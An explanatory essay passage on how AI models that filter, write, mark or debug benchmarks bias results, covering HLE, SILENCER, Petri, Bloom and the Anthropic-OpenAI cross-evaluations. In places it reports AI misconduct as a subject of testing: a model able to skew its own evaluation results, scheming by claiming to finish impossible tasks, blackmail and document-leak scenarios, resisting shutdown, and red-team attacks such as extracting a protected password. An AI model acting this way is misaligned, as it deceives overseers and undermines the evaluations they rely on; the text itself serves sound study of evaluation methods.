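Here e is the number of questions that stay only if the member votes, and l is the number that stay only if the outsider votes. The member's score on the questions kept when the outsider votes is s, and n is the number of questions kept when the member votes. None of these numbers is negative and s can't exceed 1, so the gain can't be negative.

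Suppose a panel keeps 100 questions and one member has answered 30 of them correctly. Replacing that member removes six questions it failed and adds four it solved. The replaced member now has 34 correct answers out of 98, so its score rises from 30% to 34.7%.

### How large the penalty is

The proof gives only the direction of the own-vote penalty, so Li measured its size using stored results from BigCodeBench and MMLU, drawing 100 random panels of each size. Li replaced each tested member with an outside model and recorded how much the tested member's score on the kept questions changed. Any replacement can make the kept questions easier or harder, so Li then put the same outside model in a different member's place and subtracted the resulting change in the tested member's score.

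On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points when 8 models voted and 0.39 points when 96 did. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with 8 voters and 1.03 with 64. Each vote matters less on a larger panel because it is less often the deciding one.

Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench but reduced it less on MMLU. Larger random panels also contain more models from the same line, and their votes tend to remove the questions that the whole line is good at. When Li counted the votes of related models together with a panel member's own, the penalty on MMLU was about 1.7 points with 64 models voting.

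Benchmark builders usually screen the questions first and then run the models again for the published scores, so for most filtered benchmarks the more relevant penalty is the one on answers that were not used in the vote. Li estimated it with BigCodeBench, which has two versions of each task, one with detailed documentation and one with a shorter instruction. Panels of eight voted with their answers to the detailed versions, and Li scored the members on the short ones. They lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. Across the panel sizes Li tested, from 4 to 64, the penalty on the short versions was about a third of the penalty on the answers used in the vote.

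In this case the direction of the effect depends on the data. A model that failed a task once may solve it under another prompt, and a few such changes could in principle outweigh the rest. For HLE, too, the direction depends on the data, because the published scores come from new answers. HLE also used fewer screening models and a stricter rule, so we can't assume that Li's figure of 1.24 points applies to it.

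### Models related to the panel

A model can lose points even if it didn't help choose the questions, as long as related models did. Hansol Lee and colleagues (2026), whom Li cites, compared models descended from Llama with models descended from Alibaba's Qwen that had the same total scores. In five of six benchmarks, the two groups performed very differently on more than a third of the questions. If model families differ this much in their strengths, a panel dominated by one family should make the test harder for other models in that family.

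Li tested this on BigCodeBench with pairs of eight-model panels. The first panel in each pair had four models from a single line. In the second, models of similar ability from other lines replaced three of those four. The line's remaining models, which had not voted, scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the tasks the first panel kept, relative to similar models from unaffected lines.

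Li found a clear effect of about 0.3 to 1.0 points in six of the seven model lines tested. For the seventh, Mistral, the estimate was 0.40 points but too uncertain to rule out zero. Li had decided in advance to call any effect below one point small. The effects are small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but leading models are sometimes less than a point apart.

The effect was uneven in a real panel of models. Li had stored MMLU results for five of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five did 1.68 points worse as a group than other models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, gained 1.06. Yi-6B's gain doesn't contradict the proof, because the stored results didn't come from the answers used to filter the questions.

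On the versions that MMLU-Pro uses, which have up to ten answer options instead of four, the estimated loss was similar, at 1.57 points. But about 14% of comparison groups of models that weren't used to filter the test showed a loss at least as large, so this result could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the rankings change

A penalty of a point or two matters little if it doesn't change the order of the models. For four released subsets, Li counted the pairs of models whose order on the subset was the reverse of their order on the full set. Random subsets of the same size also reverse some pairs, and the last column of the table gives the usual range. Two of the four subsets come from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and their builders did not filter them with models. SWE-bench Lite follows fixed rules about the kind of task, and human reviewers selected SWE-bench Verified.

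| Subset | Pairs of models | Pairs that changed order | Usual range for random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same questions, only models scoring at least 30% | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

In the first three subsets, the number of changes was within the range for random subsets. BigCodeBench-Hard has many changes partly because it contains only 148 tasks, too few to separate models of similar ability.

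MMLU-Pro is the exception, but most of its changes involved models that scored about as well as guessing. Guessing among four answer options gives 25%, and the weaker models scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, so their order is mostly noise. Among models that scored at least 30%, the number of changes was again within the range for random subsets, although Li chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

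None of the reversals in the table was statistically reliable. Li found 36 reliable reversals only after adding 79 models descended from those that had filtered MMLU-Pro. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. These reversals are a small share of the 11,781 pairs, but the scores of those descendants should fall the most if votes from related models matter.

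Even this result does not prove that the votes were responsible, because MMLU-Pro's builders reviewed the questions after filtering them, and the released data do not show which step removed a given question. When Li compared the kept questions with random subsets of nearly the same difficulty, the excess of changes was smaller but did not disappear.

The panel experiments are limited to two benchmarks, with one stored run per model and prompt format. Li identified model lines by name. Li also drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs, often from a few well-known models. A deliberately chosen panel could produce a larger or smaller penalty.

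### Finding hard questions or ranking models

Defenders of these benchmarks can say that the purpose is to find hard questions for future models, not to rank the models that did the screening. This is reasonable, since a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help to compare them. Experts' time is also expensive, and HLE's filter meant that reviewers had to read about 13,000 questions instead of the results of 70,000 attempts. The screening models also become outdated quickly, and Li's results give little reason to distrust the ranking of two new models unrelated to any of them.

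The defence is weaker when the screening models appear in the same table as everyone else, as they do in the HLE paper. On the text-only questions that both models answered, DeepSeek-R1 scores 8.5% and o1, a screening model, scores 7.8%. A penalty like the 1.24 points that Li measured on BigCodeBench would be enough to account for o1's deficit. Chance would also be enough, since each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The table therefore doesn't show that either model is better.

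The defence also does not cover later models built from the screening models, which may share their weaknesses. Developers often build new models from old ones, so a company whose model screened the questions could still be at a small disadvantage a generation later. Benchmark builders can reduce this disadvantage by choosing the questions with one group of models and scoring another, provided that the two groups are not closely related.

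Phang and colleagues advise against using the screening models to measure how difficult a filtered test is. The HLE paper partly relies on those models' scores, but the four models it tested that were not used for screening also scored below 14%, which is better evidence that the exam was hard.

The comparison with people is harder to defend. Phan and colleagues say that the models' low scores highlight a significant gap between AI and human experts. But they filtered out questions that models could answer and did not do the same for questions that most experts would fail. If the organisers had instead kept only questions that a panel of professors got wrong, the professors would have scored badly, and their scores would not have shown how far they were behind AI. The gap in early 2025 may well have been large, but measuring it would have required questions chosen without regard to what either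 the models or the experts got wrong.

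## Tests written by the models they measure

People wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and AI models only helped decide which ones to keep. Language models can also write the questions, and they often write the answer key too. This is much cheaper than paying experts, and it works for subjects and languages that have no good test. But the model that wrote the test is often also evaluated on it.

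Researchers at Anthropic published an early collection of such tests in 2022. It contained more than 150 sets of questions, written by language models, about how models behave, including whether they agree with users just to please them. Researchers have since used models to write tests of mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

Usually, a person first describes the task, such as multiple-choice algebra questions. The model then lists ways the questions could vary, such as by topic or number of steps. A program picks a random combination from the list, and the model writes a question to fit it and gives the correct answer. If the task has no single correct answer, as in translation, a model may also mark the responses.

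### How large the advantage is

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much a model gains from taking a test that it wrote. They call this advantage self-bias. Because one test may be harder than another, they compare the model with a group of reference models that take the same tests:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

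Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 50%. Dividing its score by the reference average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests and then took the tests written by all seven. The human-written tests were MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are proportions of the average score, so if the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 is worth about 6 percentage points.

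Contamination makes the figures for individual models unreliable. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen MATH questions in training and four had seen MMLU-Pro questions. Having seen the questions would inflate their scores on the human-written tests and hide some of their self-bias.

However, it can't explain the average. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative scores average exactly 1 on any test they all take, contaminated or not. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means the models scored about 10% above the group's average on their own tests.

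Differences in test difficulty could explain part of the measured self-bias, because dividing by the average score doesn't fully correct for them. Suppose a strong model gets 90% on a human-written test where the average is 80%, and 60% on a harder test of its own where the average is 40%. Under the Rasch model, the gap in ability is the same on both tests, but the relative score rises from 1.125 to 1.5. If strong models tend to write harder tests, some of the measured self-bias comes from the formula.

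### Where the advantage comes from

To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one part of the test. In one version, people wrote the questions and the model's answers were used as the answer key. In another, the model only reworded questions that people had written. To measure the effect of the model's choice of subjects, the researchers needed the model's questions reworded and answered by someone else. Having people do this would have taken too much work, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

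| What the model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subjects | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to the answer key. These percentages are shares of the sum of three separate effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, which is more than the advantage on the whole test, so the effects must overlap and the percentages are approximate. The figure for subjects also depends on o3-mini's answers being right. Still, the answer key's effect is so much larger than the other two that moderate errors would not change the order.

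The answer key matters so much because a model that gets an answer wrong when writing the test will often make the same mistake when taking it. Suppose model A writes 100 questions and puts the wrong answer in the key for 10 of them. Models A and B can each answer 85 of the 100 correctly.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 questions with a correct key | 83 | 77 |
| Right answers to the 10 questions with a wrong key | 2 | 8 |
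| Answers that match a wrong key | 8 | 0 |
| True score | 85 | 85 |
| Recorded score | 91 | 77 |

Model A repeats 8 of the 10 mistakes it made in the answer key and gets credit for them, while model B loses 8 marks for answering correctly. The two models are equally good but score 14 points apart, and correcting the 10 answers in the key would remove the whole gap.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models can't lose on average from using their own keys. Suppose there are T models, and model i gives answer y to a question with probability pᵢ(y). If it answers once to write the key and again, independently, to take the test, the chance that the two answers match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. Its chance of matching model j's key is the sum of pᵢ(y) × pⱼ(y). The average chance of matching one's own key, minus the average over all pairs of test-taker and key-writer, works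 out as:

average advantage = (1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

The average advantage can't be negative, because the formula for it uses squares. It is zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, because a model benefits here from agreeing with itself.

For example, suppose one model picks the first of two options on a question 90% of the time and another picks it 20% of the time. The first model matches its own key 82% of the time and the other's key only 26% of the time. The proof doesn't cover every case, though. A model that picks the first option 60% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but if a rival always picks the first option, the model would match the rival's key 60% of the time.

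In the experiment, o3-mini judged about one in eight of the models' mathematics answer keys to be wrong. The error rate ranged from 7% for QwQ-32B to 18% for Qwen-Plus, both from Alibaba. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on questions this easy, but test builders now want questions that the best models find hard, and a model writing at the limit of its ability is likely to get some answers wrong. This problem mostly disappears when a program can check the answers, as in The Token Games.

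### Mixing several authors

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, called Silencer, has several models write the test together:

1. Each model lists topics and other ways in which questions could vary. Every model then sees all the lists and merges them into one of its own, which it uses to write questions.
2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the models answer the question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final key.
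4. A program combines the tests, giving more weight to some authors than others. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average relative score. Authors whose tests agree closely with these averages gain weight, and the program repeats the calculation until the weights settle. It then draws questions from each author in proportion to its weight.

They tried this on three subjects with two methods of generating questions. On average, self-bias fell from about 0.11 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison here was with human-written benchmarks rather than o3-mini, although some of the models had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training.

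Most of the improvement came from having more than one author. In mathematics, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the authors' questions equally brought it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights brought it to 0.014. With five equal authors, a fifth of the questions come from any one model, which alone would cut a self-bias of 0.100 to 0.020.

Correcting the answer keys reduced self-bias mostly because the remaining errors were less likely to match those of the model that wrote the test. The share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. When the researchers made the tests two or four times longer without adjusting the weights, self-bias stayed at about 0.021, just as a longer test leaves a selection effect unchanged.

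The full procedure uses about 30% more computing than ordinary test generation. That seems a small increase for the benefit, but a builder who wants something simpler could get most of it by pooling questions from five or more models. The models should come from different developers, since neither pooling nor checking the answer key would catch a mistake they share.

### When the model also marks the answers

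The advantage can be larger when there is no answer key and the model also marks the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six language directions, four into English (from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish) and two from English (into Bemba and Aymara). All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each text marked the translations from 1 to 6.

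The researchers converted the marks into ranks, where 1 is best. These are the averages for the four directions into English:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two models' tests but won its own by the largest margin. Ties were common, so the three ranks in each column don't add up to 6.

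Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55, and a negative number means the model does better on its own test. They also measured the effects of writing the test and marking it separately. To test writing alone, they replaced the models' marks with those of MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality. To test marking alone, they used texts written by people.

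| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marking only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Google developed both MetricX and Gemini, but this shouldn't matter much. If MetricX gave Gemini the same small advantage on all three tests, Gemini's rank would improve on each, and the effect would cancel out in the subtraction.

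Xu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of bias compound each other. All three models showed more self-bias when they both wrote and marked than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed the most bias when they only marked. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but the figures support the conclusion that the effects add up less well than they support another explanation, that marking matters more than writing.

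Writing its own test may help a model because models avoid texts they can't translate. When the researchers asked for a translation along with each text, Gemini's MetricX score on Bemba improved from 8.49 to 2.73, where lower is better. Claude's improved only from 4.07 to 3.89.

The texts each model wrote also resembled one another, even on different topics. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same words over and over, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated an Aymara word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence.

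Xu and colleagues think this ability to repair its own faulty text gives Gemini an advantage. The effect looks small, though. The published percentages imply that Gemini kept the repetition in 47 of its 52 faulty Aymara texts, while GPT-4.1 and Claude each kept it in 49.

Choosing more varied texts helped reduce self-bias. For each model, the researchers compared the 50 texts most similar to its other texts with the 50 least similar. In the writing-only test, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 and GPT-4.1's from −0.30 to −0.20, while Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. When the models also did the marking, GPT-4.1 showed no clear improvement.

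### Why the choice of languages matters

The bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. It was never larger than 0.15 in size, and was positive in some cases and negative in others. The researchers also had the models write and mark ordinary chatbot prompts. Gemini's self-bias was −0.39 for prompts in Bemba and −0.02 for prompts in English. GPT-4.1's was −0.22 in Bemba and −0.21 in English, so writing in a widely used language does not always reduce the bias.

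Xu and colleagues concentrated on less common languages because leading models translate common ones so well that their marks barely differ. In Chinese-to-English translation, every model averaged at least 5.998 out of 6 on Gemini's test. Each model still gave itself the highest mark, but its lead over the runner-up was less than 0.05. Self-bias may be small in common languages, or the task may have been too easy to reveal it.

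The result is therefore strongest for languages that models write badly, and the effect may not be as large in an English test of law or medicine. Human-written tests are also scarcest in those languages, so developers have the most reason to use a model to write the tests.

The comparison also uses two rival models to measure true quality, and they may be wrong about the third. Human translators would be a better check. The bias matters less when the candidates are far apart in quality. All three models ranked the same three weaker open models in the same order, and mostly agreed on the size of the gaps between them.

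Writing the questions may help a model less in forecasting, as in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, because future events determine the answers, rather than an answer key based on the model's own beliefs.

### Developers who use a model to test itself

AI companies also use their models to build and repair the software that runs their tests. Anthropic disclosed an example in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such access to influence its own test results.

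Anthropic thought the risk was low because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the search for evidence presumably relied in part on tests that the model had helped to debug. But the company also used outside testers, whose work would be harder for the model to affect.

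A model can bias its results this way without having bad aims. As with faulty answer keys, people debugging a test are more likely to look into the tasks the model failed than the ones it passed, so their repairs tend to raise its score. The system card warns that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a higher score makes the model look more dangerous, so this kind of error would lead to more caution. The opposite error, in which a fault hides something the model can do, would be more serious.

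Software faults probably had little influence on one of Anthropic's main safety decisions about Opus 4.6, whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The model had already passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. Anthropic decided that it couldn't do this work, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected to Opus 4.6 and other Claude models doing so much of the evaluation. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had not allowed enough time for testing, but he would probably have accepted the release if the testing had been done properly.

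### Petri

Anthropic also uses models to write tests of behaviour. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for problems such as deception or helping with harmful requests. A person writes a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the tested model, simulating the user and the output of any software the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team that builds on Anthropic's work.

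The auditor is a separate model from the one being tested, but the same company may have made both. If so, the test could favour that company's models without anyone intending it, for example because the auditor chooses situations that they handle well.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models from several companies, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. Each tested model faced 181 situations with each auditor, and all three judges scored the results, giving 1,086 scores per model.

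Using judges from three companies reduces any favouritism, much as pooling authors does in Silencer, but doesn't remove it, because the two auditors and two of the three judges came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from the same two companies, had the best results overall. They may well have deserved those results, but the average scores can't show whether the choice of auditors and judges helped them.

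Researchers could use the same data to answer that question. Suppose a Claude auditor gives a Claude model 0.10 for deception and a GPT model 0.20, where lower is better, and a GPT auditor gives both models 0.15. Switching from the Claude auditor to the GPT auditor raises one score and lowers the other, whereas a difference in strictness alone would move both in the same direction. This would suggest that at least one auditor favours its own family. The text of the announcement doesn't include such a comparison.

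The way people choose situations for Petri could also work against Claude. Anthropic suggests testing draft situations on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether they can provoke bad behaviour. If people keep the situations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet does badly, newer Claude models could be at a slight disadvantage, like models related to those used to filter MMLU-Pro.

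### Bloom

Bloom, a tool Anthropic researchers released in December 2025, relies more heavily on a single model. It measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 16 models for four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and encouraging a user's delusions. Claude Opus 4.1 carried out every step, from interpreting the description of the behaviour and inventing situations to acting them out and scoring the results.

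The choice of model for these roles can change the results substantially. In one check, the researchers gave models secret instructions to behave oddly, such as becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most models running the conversations, the instructed model scored about 6 points higher for this behaviour than the ordinary one, on a scale of 1 to 10. With GPT-5 running them, the difference was about 1 point. In another check, Grok 4 wrote political questions that leaned more towards the Democrats than those by any other model tested.

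Gupta and colleagues also compared Opus 4.1's scores with their own on 40 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.86, the highest of the 11 judges they tested, although they had refined the instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes. This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 recognises the behaviours but weak evidence against favouritism, because a judge could put transcripts in nearly the right order while scoring Claude models half a point too leniently. To detect that leniency, the researchers would need to compare the judge's errors on Claude models with its errors on other models, and 40 transcripts are too few to do this precisely.

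Bloom's test for self-preferential bias checks whether the model being tested prefers an option labelled as its own, such as one of several equally good abstracts for a research paper. The model running the test knows which model it is testing. When the researchers used Bloom to compare four Claude models on this behaviour, Opus 4.1 ran the test on itself and knew it was doing so.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of the four models under nearly every setting, so that result is fairly solid. The ranking of the other three is less reliable because it changed considerably depending on how much reasoning Opus 4.1 did while running the test.

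### Precautions in SOMA

Some benchmark builders acknowledge the problem and try to limit it. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand body movements in videos from head-mounted cameras. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the questions and was also one of the 37 models tested.

The researchers made Gemini follow fixed templates and take the right answers from descriptions of the videos in existing datasets, which left less room for its own habits or mistakes. As a second precaution, they had four models, including Gemini, try to answer the questions without seeing the video, and removed the 1,801 questions out of 3,928 that at least two of the four got right. A person then checked the remaining questions, deleting 596 and changing 586.

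Relying on existing descriptions is probably the more useful precaution, because it deals with wrong answer keys, the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study. Filtering with Gemini's own answers removes questions that it can guess from the wording, but may also create an own-vote penalty. The two effects would change Gemini's score in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

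Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the questions, scored 34.8%, the lowest of the seven closed models. But the two best closed models were also from Google. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 44.8%. The best model overall was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with 50.0%.

People wrote the 101 questions about how many times a movement is repeated, so these offer a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.7% on them and GPT-5.1 scored 40.6%, although Gemini led by 6.6 points on the whole test. A family advantage could explain this reversal, but it could easily have another cause. Counting is a different skill from the others tested, and with so few questions each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Tashkovska and colleagues could get a clearer answer by having another company's model write questions from the same video descriptions and checking whether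 the Gemini models keep their lead.

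## Red-teaming and safety tests: who chooses the attacks

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, such as a message that gets a chatbot to reveal a password it was told to protect. People or other AI models can do the searching. AI developers do much of this testing on their own models, so they also choose many of the attacks.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Each attack is an item, and the candidate does well when the attacks fail. Nobody has a list of every attack someone might try, so results can't be compared with a complete item pool. The rate depends on which goals the organisers pick, who attacks, how many tries they get and when they stop.

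### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. One attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of succeeding at least once in several tries is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per try)^(number of tries)

If each attack has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 200 tries, it is about 98%. One company could therefore report 2% and another 64% for the same model, and both would be right. The 64% figure matters more if attackers need only one success and can keep trying without penalty. The 2% figure is a better guide if the developer suspends accounts after one or two failed attempts.

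The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever the goal. Suppose instead that attacks on a model always succeed for 2 goals out of 100 and never for the other 98. One attempt at each goal would still succeed 2% of the time on average, but 50 attempts at each would achieve only the same 2 goals. Testers have to try the same goals repeatedly to tell this model from the first one. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their fiftieth try may be better than their first.

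The choice of goals matters just as much. If attacks on a model never succeed for 90 goals and succeed half the time for 10 others, the attack success rate is 5%. Removing 50 of the first 90 goals doubles the rate to 10% without changing the model.

Stopping rules can also distort the result, though less obviously. Suppose many testers each have a 2% chance of success per try and stop as soon as they succeed. A few succeed on the first try and record a rate of 100%, while others need 100 tries and record 1%. The average of the testers' rates is about 8%, four times the true chance. Dividing total successes by total tries avoids this error.

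Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack method works better. They use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to set out when two rates are comparable. Some comparisons fail because the rates measure different things, such as success in one try and success within 50 tries. Others fail because the measurement isn't valid, for example when an automatic grader counts harmless answers as harmful.

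Testing two models with the same attacks, number of attempts and graders makes the comparison only partly fair. If the testers found the attacks by working on one of the models, that model starts at a disadvantage, much as it would on a benchmark made of questions it had failed.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. It said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own much better.

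| OpenAI's test | How OpenAI chose the items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Prompts that people found while attacking OpenAI's models | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Harmful requests | 60 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit, in about 20 versions each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude, mostly because of marking errors |
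| Maths tutor | Prompts asking a tutor to give away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well, and Opus 4 did much worse than Sonnet |
| Short factual questions | Questions designed to be hard for ChatGPT | Claude declined to answer far more often |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios, almost all developed against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Almost no difference between the companies |

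In the first test, red-teamers had talked with particular OpenAI models to find prompts that might get the models to break their instructions. OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to every model. It said that Claude's lead was expected, since the prompts targeted OpenAI's own models, and that Claude might have weaknesses the test didn't cover.

A second set of prompts would help measure this advantage. The same people could spend as long attacking Claude, then test OpenAI's models on the prompts they find. Suppose each company's model fails on 40% of the prompts found by attacking it and 20% of those found by attacking its rival. The two models would fail equally often on the combined set, but on either half alone, one would fail twice as often as the other.

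The scheming test has a similar bias in its design, but its result is less clear. OpenAI developed it with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In one scenario, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the test checks whether it claims to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse.

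OpenAI's models did no worse than Claude on these scenarios, even though OpenAI had used o3-mini to develop the first versions, which might have put its models at a disadvantage. Perhaps they would have done better than Claude on neutral scenarios. Or the disadvantage may have been small, since the comparison included only relatives of o3-mini. Li also found small penalties for related models, though on a different kind of test.

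The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, schemed less than 5% of the time, or schemed less than half the time.

### What counts as a failure

OpenAI's main measure for harmful requests averages only the worst 10% of a model's responses. If a model answers 20 versions of a question and gives one fully harmful answer and 19 harmless ones, its ordinary average is 95%. The worst 10% are two answers, one harmful and one harmless, so it scores 50% on OpenAI's measure. Scoring the worst responses is sensible for a safety test because attackers will use whatever works, but that 50% is not comparable with an ordinary average from another company.

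Marking was a bigger problem. OpenAI's staff checked the automatic grader's scores by hand and found many errors. In one test, the models were asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, and OpenAI concluded that they explained most of why Claude seemed to do worse than o3 and o4-mini.

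OpenAI deserves credit for reporting those errors, since they favoured its own models. But readers still have to trust that the company looked hard enough for errors. An outside tester with the transcripts could check a random sample.

In the tutor test, OpenAI lowered its own models' scores by leaving out a message from the software developer that takes priority over the user's. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, and OpenAI wanted a more direct comparison. This was fairer to Claude, but it meant testing OpenAI's models without a protection that real products can use.

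The mix of prompts in that test could also decide which model does better. Sonnet 4 and o3 each resisted a kind of persuasion that was more likely to work on the other. Suppose one model fails on 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and the other does the reverse. If 80% of the prompts are of the first kind, the first model fails 16% of the time and the other 34%, but if 80% are of the second kind, those rates swap.

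The models could decline to answer the factual questions. Claude often did, up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always tried, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. When they did answer, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong. Whether o3 or Claude did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. The models also had no access to the web, and OpenAI says the test becomes almost trivial when they can browse.

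### Anthropic's half of the exercise

Anthropic relied more on AI to choose the attacks. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the tested models, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model. Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

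The same summary lists ways this may have been unfair to OpenAI. Claude models did much of the scoring and summarising. Most of the tests ran in software that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged its reasoning models, and some used a feature that OpenAI doesn't offer to outside customers.

o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures. If Claude's involvement gave Claude models an advantage, it wasn't enough to put Opus 4 ahead. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with harmful projects much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did.

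The results are most convincing where the two companies agree. VentureBeat noted that both found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Their results for o4-mini are harder to reconcile. It resisted most harmful requests in OpenAI's test but often cooperated in Anthropic's, where the simulated conversations were longer and the instructions sometimes permissive. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would think o4-mini was safer than someone who read only Anthropic's.

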